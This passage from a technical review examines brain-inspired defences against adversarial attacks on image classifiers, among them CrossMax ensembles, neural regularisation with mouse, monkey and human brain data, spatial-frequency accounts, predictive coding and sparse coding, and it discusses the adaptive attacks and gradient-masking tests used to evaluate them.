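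The second ingredient, which has nothing to do with the eye, is a vote among the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan chose this after attaching a simple linear classifier to each intermediate layer and finding that an attack on the network's final answer barely affected most of these classifiers. If an attack makes the last layer classify a dog as a car, the middle layers still mostly represent a dog. Attacks on early layers likewise left the late ones largely intact.

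An ordinary average would be a poor way to count the votes, because one fooled layer with an enormous score could outweigh the rest. CrossMax, the rule that Fort and Lakshminarayanan devised, limits the influence of any one layer in three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
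3. For each class, take the third-highest score across the layers. The class with the highest result wins.

In this invented example, only the last of five layers misclassifies an attacked picture of a dog. Each cell lists the scores for dog, cat and car.

| Layer | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, 0, −3 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
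| 3 | 5, 2, 2 | 0, −3, −3 | 0, −1, −3 |
| 4 | 6, 3, 2 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −1, −4 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 25 | −24, −25, 0 | −24, −23, 0 |

Averaging the original scores gives 4.2 for dog, 2.0 for cat and 6.2 for car, so the average selects "car", the fooled layer's class. The third-highest values in the last column are 0 for dog, −1 for cat and −3 for car, so CrossMax selects "dog". An attacker has to fool several layers at once to change that result.

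Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained three such models and combined them with CrossMax again. At 8/255, under AutoAttack's version for random models, they reported 71.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The best adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard scored 73.7% and 42.7%. Adding a little adversarial training raised the ensemble's scores to 78.1% and 51.3%. A single network with the multi-resolution input but no voting scored 41.4% on CIFAR-10.

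The paper's own table already gave reason to doubt the CIFAR-100 ensemble's headline accuracy of 48.2%. It also lists accuracy at each of AutoAttack's two stages, and the second figure is 37.3%. The headline figure comes from running the attacked images through the network again with fresh noise. AutoAttack's early stopping on random models probably explains the gap.

### The attack without CrossMax

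Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated the defence within months in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. The group included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defences. The researchers trained single models with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's released code and first confirmed that AutoAttack gave similar results, 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100.

Two existing tests then pointed to gradient masking. In the first, a plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, but became much smoother when the randomness was switched off. In the second, the last layer was retrained so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found it only 60% of the time.

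CrossMax was a large part of the problem. In the example above, the final score for "car" comes mainly from whichever layer ranks third. The gradient shows how to raise that layer's score but gives little information about the others, and once the attack raises it enough, another layer takes third place. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this changing target as an advantage against attackers, but it makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

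So Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average while they computed the perturbation, then gave the finished image to the full defence. An average lets the gradient act on every layer at once. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had described a similar attack at about the same time in a public comment on the paper. Zhang and colleagues also averaged gradients over the random noise and shifts. They then refined the images with a few more steps against the real model, which works better once an image is close to being misclassified. They restarted this last stage several times. None of these techniques was new. The early steps had the following effect on 100 test images.

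| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against the averaged model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |

The first version of the paper reported that the complete attack left 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Those two figures were wrong.

### The mistake and the reply

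*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to the restarts. Each round kept its changes within 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and twenty rounds could take it to 160/255, enough noise to hide the picture. Fort reported the problem in December 2024. Zhang agreed the same day, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later.

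In the revised version, which enforces the budget, Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The early steps in the table should be unaffected, because Fort found that the PGD routine itself respected the budget.

The correction changes the result less than the size of the bug might suggest. The 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100 are both upper bounds. Guessing would give about the same result on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it would give 1%, so some robustness may be real, but 14% is a third of what the best adversarially trained model scored on the leaderboard.

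Fort replied that the defence keeps "non-trivial" robustness and that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a weak demonstration version. Under Fort's own adaptive attacks, a stronger model that used all 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure Fort called preliminary. Even if it holds, it is less than half of the 48% originally reported. The demonstration version had also scored about 48% under AutoAttack before the adaptive attack lowered its accuracy.

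It is hard to say how much of the remainder comes from imitating the eye. Zhang and colleagues attacked the whole system. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 before the final stages came from leaving out CrossMax, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had modelled on auctions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's figure for the multi-resolution input alone comes from AutoAttack.

### Attacks that look like their target

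The images produced by attacking the model were another reason, besides its accuracy, to take the defence seriously. Fort and Lakshminarayanan followed the model's gradients with a very large perturbation budget, up to 128/255. Attacks on ordinary classifiers produce what looks like static, but this one turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle, and gave a cloud the dark outline of a snowy mountain. Starting from a plain grey image, it produced a recognisable apple. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually look meaningful to people will also be robust.

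This had some basis, because adversarially trained models often have gradients that look meaningful to people. Zhang and colleagues thought the pictures were perhaps the most convincing evidence in the paper, since they suggested both that gradients could pass through the defence and that the model used the same features as people. But such gradients don't imply robustness, and this model had little despite gradients that looked strikingly meaningful. A gradient can point the right way over a long distance, which is enough to draw an apple, and still be too jagged over short distances to guide a search within 8/255.

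Fort later offered evidence at the standard budget of 8/255. At a lecture in November 2024, the audience saw two attacked images that the model had misclassified, a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Choosing from a short list of classes, most people gave the same answers as the model. Fort argues that such cases should perhaps not count as failures, because the attack has changed what the picture shows. That is a fair objection to treating every change at 8/255 as invisible, particularly in images only 32 pixels wide. But two images can't show how often attacks have this effect, and it would have to happen very often to account for a fall from 48% to 14%.

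The original paper also contains a counterexample to its own hypothesis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven ordinary, undefended ImageNet classifiers together, using a perturbation built up from every resolution between 1 and 224 pixels, with added noise and small shifts. The results again looked like the target classes. The classifiers were still as easy to fool as before, so this resemblance came from how the attack was constructed.

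## Training networks to match recorded brain activity

For every defence described so far, researchers first chose a feature of vision to copy, whether a filter, a kind of noise or a pattern of eye movements. Training on recorded brain activity avoids that choice. Researchers show pictures to an animal or a person, measure how the visual cortex responds, and train a network to classify images while keeping its internal activity similar to the measurements. If something about the brain's responses makes recognition robust, the network might learn it even if nobody has identified it.

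This method is neural regularisation. A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss that favours some solutions over others, and here it favours brain-like activity:

L = L_task + α · L_neural

L_task is the usual cross-entropy, L_neural measures the mismatch between the network's activity and the brain's responses to the same images, and α sets the weight of L_neural. L_neural is used only during training, so the finished network has no added noise, filter or voting rule to disturb its gradients. Standard attacks therefore test its robustness more reliably than they test that of most of the earlier defences.

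However, L_neural uses only unaltered pictures, so it does not specify how the network should respond when someone changes a picture slightly. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, argued that a picture and its adversarial version look the same to a viewer, so the brain's responses to them are probably similar, and a network with brain-like activity should also respond similarly to both. The approach therefore relies on training with unaltered pictures generalising to attacked ones.

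### Matching similarities or predicting responses

Li, Brendel and colleagues compared the brain and the network through pairs of images. For each image they took the responses of all the recorded neurons, subtracted the average response over all images, and scaled the result to length 1. The similarity of two images is then the cosine of the angle between their response vectors. Suppose three neurons respond to one image at 2, 1 and −2 relative to their averages, and to another at 2, 2 and −1. Both vectors have length 3, and their cosine is (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89, so these neurons treat the two images as much alike. The same calculation on a layer of the network gives a second similarity for the same pair, and the loss penalises the difference:

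L_neural = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so the loss distinguishes between very similar images. If the network's similarity for the pair above is 0.5, the penalty is (0.55 − 1.42)², or about 0.75. Because the loss compares similarities, it doesn't require matching individual units to neurons.

The other usual measure is regression. A trained linear readout W predicts the neurons' responses r(x) from the activity z(x) of some layer, and the loss is the squared error:

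L_neural = ‖W z(x) − r(x)‖²

Li, Brendel and colleagues consider matching similarity a tighter constraint than fitting a readout, because a readout can compensate for many changes in the layer. For example, if the readout W ignores some of the layer's features, those features can take any values without affecting the predicted brain activity. They can therefore include fragile features that the classifier uses and an attacker can exploit.

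Both measures require less noisy data than brain recordings provide. In the mouse experiment, similarities computed from single presentations correlated at only 0.39 with those from repeated presentations. Li, Brendel and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses, and similarities computed from its predictions correlated at 0.73. When they used the raw responses as the training target instead, most of the benefit for noisy images disappeared. The later experiments on monkey V1 and human brain scans also used predicted responses, so each classifier learned from another artificial network's estimate of brain activity.

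### Mouse V1

Li, Brendel and colleagues chose mice because genetic tools let researchers record about 8,000 V1 neurons at once. The mice could run on a treadmill while they viewed 5,100 greyscale ImageNet pictures for half a second each. The 5,000 pictures shown only once gave about 12.5 million pairs, and the team averaged each pair's neural similarity over eight recording sessions. They then trained a ResNet18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and reproduce these similarities at the same time, which roughly doubled the training time.

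One control network was trained to match the mouse similarities after they had been shuffled among the image pairs. Another was trained to match similarities from a layer of an ordinary classifier known to resemble V1. With the heaviest random noise, the network trained on the real mouse similarities classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an unregularised network. The controls fell in between.

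The adversarial attacks searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 images that caused an error. The L-infinity attack was PGD, and the L2 attack followed the boundary between classes. These are the median sizes of those changes, with the L-infinity figures converted to steps of 1/255.

| Training target | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64/255 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.71/255 | 0.11 |
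| Shuffled mouse data | 0.77/255 | 0.11 |
| Mouse data | 0.87/255 | 0.13 |

Training with the mouse data raised the median L-infinity perturbation needed to fool the network by 36%, but shuffled data produced more than half of that increase. Matching the similarities to the correct images therefore added only about 0.1/255. Li, Brendel and colleagues report 7.4/255 for adversarial training, 8.5 times the figure for their own network, and suggest combining the two methods.

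### Monkey V1 and IT

Primate vision is closer to ours. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained a VGG-19 network to classify images while one of its intermediate layers predicted, by regression, the responses of 458 V1 neurons. The responses were recorded from two macaques as they viewed about 24,000 grey images for 120 milliseconds each. The images to classify came from a greyscale version of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The training adjusted the balance between the two tasks automatically.

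They tested the network only on common corruptions, so the experiment did not directly measure robustness to adversarial attacks. For each of 14 corruptions, they divided the network's accuracy by that of a baseline trained on classification alone, then averaged the ratios. The network trained on monkey responses scored 118%, and the one trained on shuffled responses scored 98%. For example, an improvement from 20% accuracy to 23.6% would give a score of 118%. The network trained on monkey responses beat the baseline on nine of the corruptions, mainly kinds of noise, blur and digital damage, but not on weather effects such as fog. On unaltered images its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 49.3% for the baseline.

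Safarani and colleagues also included a positive control. They trained the early layers of a network on corrupted images, recorded its responses to clean images, and trained a new network to match those responses. The new network became nearly as robust to corruptions as the first, although its training included no corrupted images. Matching responses to clean images can therefore transfer robustness, at least for corruptions and between artificial networks.

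The third experiment used recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the end of the ventral stream, and did test adversarial attacks. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained to match these recordings became more robust to attacks and that their behaviour on images became more like people's. If IT is a better training target than V1, robustness should rise as the recordings come from later areas. Testing that requires data from several areas and the same training procedure for each.

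### Seven areas of the human brain

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained networks to match human brain activity, using a public collection of functional MRI scans. These scans measure changes in blood flow rather than the firing of single neurons. The main results come from one person who viewed 9,841 photographs, and data from three other people showed a similar pattern. For each of seven brain areas, a ResNet18 learned to predict the activity from the picture. Its predictions then served as the target for a second ResNet18, which was also learning to classify 50 kinds of object from ImageNet. Before attacking the second network, the researchers removed the part that predicted brain activity.

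All seven brain-guided networks were more robust than the controls under L-infinity PGD. Guidance from V1 and V2 improved robustness least, and by about the same amount. V4 improved it more, the later areas LO, VO and PHC more still, and TO (temporal-occipital cortex) the most. The order was the same under AutoAttack, the one-step attack and two L2 attacks. It was also the same on CIFAR-100, where the gains were smaller, and when the networks supplied features for image captioning.

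Of the four control networks, one had no brain target and one had to match the output of a predictor with random weights. The other two had to match predictions of V1 or TO activity, but for a different image from the one they were classifying. All four were about equally easy to attack. The random target shows that an extra task does not by itself make a network robust. The mismatched targets show that the general statistics of brain activity are not enough either, because the network needs responses to the image it is classifying.

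Mismatched targets, however, are a weaker control than they may seem. If the targets are unrelated to the images, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average response for every image. The readout can output that average whatever the rest of the network computes, so training with mismatched targets probably constrains the network little more than training with no target. The shuffled mouse data constrained the network more, because they still specified a definite similarity for each pair of images, and they did improve robustness.

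Shuffling also cannot show that the useful information has to come from a brain, because it destroys everything that links the target to the image, including information that a simple calculation could supply. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) compared the V1 similarities from Li, Brendel and colleagues' predictive model with similarities computed directly from the pixels. The two correlated at 0.83, so pixel similarity accounts for about 69% of the variation in the V1 similarities. The paper proposes using pixel similarities as the target instead. Testing whether brain data are necessary requires a non-neural target that is as informative as the neural one. The closest attempt in these experiments was the ordinary classifier in the mouse study. It gave a smaller gain than the mouse data, but it was only one choice of target.

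The ranking of brain areas may simply reflect differences in data quality. TO had the cleanest scanner signal of the seven areas, and the predictor for TO was the most accurate. Shao, Ma and colleagues say they cannot tell whether TO helped most because of what it represents or because its data were better. TO is known mainly for its sensitivity to motion, so it is surprising that it helped most in a test of object recognition. Adding noise to the TO data until they were no better than the V1 data would help to separate the two explanations.

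### The gains at standard budgets

The human study is hard to compare with other defences because Shao, Ma and colleagues plot accuracy under attack as a fraction of each network's own accuracy on unaltered images. On this measure, a network that falls from 80% to 40% scores 50%, while one that falls from 60% to 36% scores 60%, although it gets fewer attacked images right. They show the results as curves and do not give robust accuracies as numbers. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), describes the differences as prominent at 4/255, a common attack budget for ImageNet. The gains therefore extend to a standard budget, but they were measured on a 50-class task, without an adversarially trained network for comparison.

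Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) reported clearer numbers for the two V1 methods in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They trained new networks with the mouse and monkey data and attacked both, adding the adversarial test that Safarani and colleagues had left out. They aimed each attack at a chosen wrong class and measured the L-infinity budget at which half the attacks succeeded.

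| Data and task | Baseline | Brain-regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, greyscale CIFAR-10 | 1.25/255 | 2.89/255 |
| Monkey V1, greyscale Tiny ImageNet | 1.84/255 | 2.46/255 |

The mouse-trained network withstood changes 2.3 times as large as the baseline did, a much bigger improvement than in 2019. These changes are larger than the earlier ones partly because forcing a particular wrong answer takes a larger change than causing any error at all.

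Even so, the networks have little robustness at the usual attack budgets. For the mouse-trained network, the smallest successful perturbation averaged 3.09/255, with a standard deviation of 1.61/255. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is three standard deviations above that average, so attacks of that size would probably succeed on nearly every image. For the monkey-trained network, the average was 2.64/255, and a budget of 4/255 is about one standard deviation above it. Matching V1 seems to make small attacks harder, much as simulating V1 did in VOneNet, but to provide far less robustness than adversarial training.

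### The case for low spatial frequencies

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues proposed that brain data helps by steering a network towards low spatial frequencies. The spatial frequency of a pattern is how often it repeats across the image, so low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine texture. They analysed the mouse V1 similarities and found that a few components described most of their structure and responded to coarse patterns in the image.

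Brain-regularised networks relied more on low frequencies than the baseline did, and they improved most on high-frequency corruptions such as pixel noise. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues also tested the networks on hybrid images, which combine the broad shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another. They varied the cutoff frequency between the two pictures until a network was equally likely to name either. This cutoff was 0.53 of the highest frequency the image could hold for the baseline and 0.37 for the mouse-trained network, so the mouse-trained network could recognise the coarse picture from less detail.

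The smallest perturbations that fooled the mouse-trained network also had lower spatial frequencies, with half their power below 0.316 cycles per pixel, compared with 0.442 for the baseline. Perturbations shifted in the same direction for networks made robust without brain data, by adversarial training or by training on altered images. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* similarly reports that robust networks have preferred frequencies closer to those of V1.

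The monkey data fit this account less well. The half-power frequency fell only from 0.316 to 0.306, although the network withstood attacks a third larger. Safarani and colleagues had also tested a frequency explanation. They reconstructed noisy images from the activity of their monkey-trained network, then gave the original noisy images the same mixture of frequencies as the reconstructions. If the network had only filtered out high frequencies, the two sets should have looked alike. But the reconstructions had less background noise and clearer edges, so filtering could not explain everything.

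Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues went beyond correlations by putting a fixed blur in front of a network, and found that it improved robustness to both attacks and corruptions. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels passes a striped pattern that repeats every ten pixels at 64% of its strength, but one that repeats every four pixels at only 6%. Even an attacker who knows about the blur has to put most of the perturbation into coarse patterns. Removing high frequencies can therefore help, but this does not establish that brain-regularised networks gain their robustness in the same way, because they have no such filter and the attacker can use any frequency. Shao, Ren and colleagues add that a blurring layer changes the gradients used in both training and attack, which makes its benefit harder to interpret.

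### A band that people use

A competing proposal focused on medium frequencies. According to Shao, Ren and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues found in 2023 that people recognise objects through a narrow band of frequencies, the "human channel". In an image 224 pixels wide, this band runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image, so its patterns repeat every four to eight pixels. Noise in the band severely impairs recognition, but noise outside it has little effect, even at low frequencies. Ordinary networks use a wider range, and those that relied more on the human channel tended to be more robust to attacks. Many blurs leave part of the human channel intact, so the benefits attributed to low frequencies might have come from it instead.

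Shao, Ren and colleagues tested both ideas on the networks from the human brain-scan study. They attacked each network with PGD at 4/255, kept the successful perturbations, and measured how much of the perturbations' power fell into each frequency band. An attack limited in size should concentrate on the patterns the network is most sensitive to, so a large share of power in one band indicates that the network relies heavily on that band. They then compared the change in each band's share of power with the change in robustness, both relative to the unguided baseline, across the seven brain-guided networks and three of the controls.

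| Cycles per image | Pixels per cycle | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | More than 64 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | 16 to 32 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 4 to 8 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | 2 to 4 | −0.81 |

A rank correlation of 0.98 means that ranking the networks by their reliance on the human channel gives almost the same order as ranking them by robustness. This is about as strong as correlational evidence gets, and it supports Subramanian and colleagues' proposal better than it supports the low-frequency one.

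### Training for the band directly

But the ten networks differed mainly in their training target. If guidance by later brain areas changes a network in several ways at once, those changes will be correlated across the networks even if none causes another. More reliance on the human channel could produce robustness, or some third change in how the network represents objects could produce both. To find out, researchers would need to change the reliance without using brain data and see whether robustness follows.

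Shao, Ren and colleagues did this by phase scrambling. Any image is a sum of striped waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase. Moving the waves of a given frequency to random positions destroys the shapes they form together but keeps their strength. They scrambled 30% or 50% of the training images, leaving only the chosen frequency band intact, so that the network had to learn to use it. They left the test images unaltered. They trained five networks for each condition on the same 50 classes and attacked them using PGD with maximum perturbations from 1/255 to 7/255.

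The networks trained towards the human channel relied on it more, as intended, but were less robust than the baseline, and stronger training reduced robustness further. Training towards both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. So the near-perfect correlation did not reflect a cause that could improve robustness by itself. One reason may be how the researchers measured reliance. An attacker gains more by disturbing a band that the network depends on more, so greater reliance was not guaranteed to protect the network.

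Training networks to rely on low frequencies gave either no gain in robustness or a modest one. In a separate comparison, with training matched to that of the brain-guided networks, the two best low-frequency methods shifted reliance towards low frequencies two to four times as far as brain guidance had. One still did no better than any of the brain-guided networks, and the other only matched the network guided by LO. If low frequencies were the main cause of the robustness, the larger shift should have produced a larger gain. They may contribute, but they cannot account for the whole effect.

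Shao, Ren and colleagues then did the reverse, scrambling only one band to discourage the network from using it. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced it more. A network may therefore need some information from the human channel but gain nothing from relying on it more.

Scrambling so much of the training data may hurt a network whichever band survives. However, the lowest-frequency condition also destroyed much of each altered image, and it did not make the networks less robust. The description of the method also leaves a discrepancy unresolved, because it centres the human-channel mask at 4.5 octaves, or about 23 cycles per image, which is below the band. Measured reliance did rise in the band itself, so the training seems to have had the intended effect, but a repeat with a mask centred on the band would settle the question. Finally,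 the experiment changed what the networks saw during training, not how individual units were tuned. A design that fixes the tuning of units, as a real visual cortex partly does, might behave differently.

Shao, Ren and colleagues also compared the networks' representations with the brain scans. The frequency-trained networks were hardly closer to the brain than the baseline was, whereas the brain-guided ones were clearly closer in V1 and V4. Training on a band affects where in the spectrum a network finds information but doesn't specify which information to extract. The researchers suspect that robustness depends on how images are arranged in the network's internal space, with pictures of the same kind of object in compact groups that are easy to separate. They cite the 2025 revision of the human study, retitled *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*,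 which found that giving a network only the coarse features of the human arrangement was enough to reproduce the pattern of robustness gains. If a coarse arrangement is enough, it may not have to come from a brain scanner, and a target built from category names or ordinary image features would be an easy and informative control.

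## Feedback, sparse coding and spiking

Training on brain recordings changes what a network learns but not its architecture. Other researchers have changed the architecture by adding feedback connections like those in the cortex, inhibition between neighbouring neurons, or spikes, the brief all-or-nothing pulses through which neurons communicate. All three make gradients harder to compute, so how robust these networks appear depends heavily on how the attacker dealt with that.

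### Predictions from higher layers

Predictive coding is a theory of the brain's backward connections in which each stage of the visual system predicts the activity of the stage below and uses the error to correct its own activity. Suppose a unit predicts a pixel's brightness as twice its own activity. If its activity is 0.3 and the true brightness is 1, it predicts 0.6 and the squared error is (1 − 0.6)². One step of gradient descent on this error, with a step size of 0.1, raises the activity to 0.46 and the prediction to 0.92. In a deep network, such corrections might move the representation of an altered image back towards that of the original.

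Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added predictive coding to two classifiers that were already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They froze the forward connections and trained new backward ones to reconstruct each layer from the layer above, using only unaltered images. The finished network makes one ordinary forward pass and then repeatedly updates the activity h of each layer n:

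hₙ(t+1) = β · W hₙ₋₁(t+1) + λ · dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ) · hₙ(t) − α · ∇Eₙ₋₁(t)

The first term is the usual forward signal, with weights W. The second contains dₙ, the prediction from the layer above, and the third keeps part of the layer's previous activity. The last term moves layer n in the direction that reduces Eₙ₋₁, the mean squared error of layer n's prediction of the layer below. Choksi and colleagues initially set β to 0.8, λ to 0.1 and α to 0.01, so the forward signal dominates.

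The updates helped a little against heavy random noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, 15 updates raised EfficientNetB0's accuracy from 17.0% to 23.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.3% to 75.4%.

Choksi and colleagues tested adversarial robustness on 1,000 images that the network classified correctly at every timestep, aiming each attack at a specific wrong class. They used iterative gradient attacks with L-infinity and L2 budgets, and plotted success rates instead of giving robust accuracies. On average, the attacks succeeded less often after more updates, but the network withstood only slightly larger perturbations. They say it remained far from the best defences. They don't state whether the gradients ran through every update, but they also attacked EfficientNetB0 with HopSkipJump, which needs only the network's predicted classes, and again found some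 improvement. This makes a small real benefit more likely, though the HopSkipJump test covered only 100 images.

### Feedback combined with adversarial training

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, used feedback from the network's own guess about the class. A backward pathway generates the features g that would fit this guess, and the network moves its current features h part of the way towards them before classifying again:

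h ← h + η · (g − h)

The feedback also changes how units respond. Where it is negative, a unit passes on negative inputs instead of positive ones.

The network was more robust than an ordinary one on Fashion-MNIST without any adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of network adversarially and attacked them at 8/255 with PGD and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from changes in the network's output. Each attack targeted either the output of the first forward pass or the final output, which are the same in a network without feedback.

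| Attack | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% |
| PGD on the final output | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% |
| SPSA on the final output | 66.6% | 51.5% |

Huang and colleagues report the lowest figure for each network, which gives feedback an advantage of 6.6 percentage points. They ran PGD through every recurrent step, but used an approximate gradient because the switching units have no exact one. In their Fashion-MNIST experiments without adversarial training, attacking the whole network was less effective than attacking only the first pass. They attributed this to the approximation and to the length of the computation.

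The SPSA results suggest that the approximation hid much of the network's weakness. SPSA has to estimate its gradients, so it was predictably less effective than PGD against the network without feedback, by 24 points, but it was only two points less effective against the feedback network's final output. If PGD had worked equally well on both networks, it should have brought the feedback network well below 49%. SPSA on the final output left the feedback network 15 points less accurate than the network without feedback, although on Fashion-MNIST there was no difference between them under SPSA. The feedback network was also trained with extra loss terms, including one that pulled the features generated from attacked images towards those of clean images.

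No one seems to have published an attack on either design that uses accurate gradients through every step, so the benefit of feedback has not been shown to withstand one. *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024) proposes using predictive coding to return perturbed images to their original form. A defence like this needs the same test, since Boytsov and colleagues showed that even a front end that hardly changes the image can mask gradients.

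### Competition between neurons

Sparse coding is the idea that the visual cortex represents each image with a few active neurons out of many. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, used a standard version, which chooses the activities a that minimise

½ · ‖s − Φa‖² + λ · Σᵢ |aᵢ|

where s is the image and each column of Φ is the feature that one neuron represents, such as an edge. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the image, and the second penalises activity. A network called a locally competitive algorithm, or LCA, finds the minimum through inhibition. Neuron k has an internal state u, which changes over time with a time constant τ, and is active only when u exceeds the threshold λ:

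τ · duₖ/dt = bₖ − Σₙ Gₖₙaₙ − uₖ

aₖ = max(0, uₖ − λ)

Here bₖ measures how well the image matches the neuron's feature, and Gₖₙ measures how much that feature overlaps with the feature of another neuron n. Neurons with similar features therefore inhibit each other most strongly.

In a small example, two neurons respond to a two-pixel image. Neuron A has the feature (1, 0) and neuron B has the feature (0.6, 0.8). The overlap between the features is 0.6, and the threshold is 0.1. The image (1, 0) gives A an input of 1 and B an input of 0.6. Without competition, subtracting the threshold would give activities of 0.9 and 0.5. With competition, A settles at 0.9 and inhibits B by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. That leaves B at 0.06, below the threshold, so B is silent.

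Now an attacker raises the second pixel by 0.04. Without competition, B's activity rises from 0.5 to 0.532. With competition, B's internal state rises only from 0.06 to 0.092, so B stays silent, A's activity doesn't change, and the perturbation doesn't affect the output. The threshold alone could not have blocked the perturbation, because without inhibition B was already well above it.

The protection has limits. B becomes active once the second pixel rises by more than 0.05. An attacker can also raise the first pixel, which A represents, by 0.04, and A's activity then rises by the full 0.04.

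Paiton and colleagues argue more generally that lateral inhibition should force attacks to change meaningful parts of the image. For an ordinary unit, all the images that produce a given response lie on a flat surface. In a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), these surfaces curve, so a neuron's response falls off as the image departs from its preferred feature. They confirmed the curvature for 100 neurons, each in 600 two-dimensional slices of image space, and found more of it in networks with more neurons per pixel. An attacker's gradient is perpendicular to the surface, so the curvature turns it towards the features that neurons represent. They report that networks with lateral inhibition were more robust. However, changing a meaningful feature slightly may still be enough to fool a classifier.

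### Sparse coding under white-box attack

Early evidence for sparse coding as a defence came from transferred attacks, which use adversarial examples made for other networks. In one set of tests, these examples fooled every model except a deep sparse coding network. A network that resists transferred examples may still be fooled by an attacker who knows the network. Choksi and colleagues cite Kim, Rego and colleagues' *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (2020) among the studies that use sparse coding to make deep learning robust.

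LCANets, which Teti and colleagues introduced in 2022, put an LCA layer at the front of a convolutional network. *LCANets++* (2023) used white-box attacks on audio classifiers to test this design and a new version with several LCA layers.

| Budget | Ordinary network, PGD | LCANet, PGD | LCANet++, PGD | LCANet++, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 93.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.01 | 38.2% | 2.8% | 58.8% | 67.9% |
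| 0.016 | 14.7% | 0.5% | 58.5% | 41.8% |
| 0.03 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 41.4% |

The original LCANet was much easier to attack than the ordinary network. The new version looks far more robust, but tripling the budget hardly made PGD more effective, and at the two larger budgets the one-step attack did more damage than PGD. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns as symptoms of gradient masking, so the 57% is probably too high. Measuring by how much would require an attack on the new version that avoids the suspect gradients.

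Bakiskan and colleagues tried harder to break their own defence. Their encoder compares each 4-by-4-pixel patch of a CIFAR-10 image with 500 learned features and keeps the 50 strongest matches, a simple form of competition. It then drops each match with a probability of 95%, removes any below a threshold, and keeps only the sign of the rest. The threshold is three times the largest change an attacker could make to a match, so the attacker can add or remove matches but can't reverse the sign of one. A decoder turns the result into an array the size of the image, and an ordinary classifier labels it. The system averages its answers over ten random runs.

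At 8/255, accuracy was 61.3% under a white-box PGD attack that used a smooth stand-in for the thresholding step and averaged gradients over 40 random draws. Bakiskan and colleagues then built a substitute system with the same encoder, but trained its decoder to reconstruct the image. Because the decoder's output resembled the original image, they could skip the encoder and decoder when computing gradients. Perturbations made against the substitute lowered the real system's accuracy to 39.5%.

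They also removed one component at a time and retrained the system.

| Version | Unaltered images | White-box PGD | Transfer from substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.1% | 61.3% | 39.5% |
| Without thresholding and signs | 81.7% | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Without random dropping | 76.9% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Without selecting the top 50 | 65.7% | 23.4% | 30.0% |

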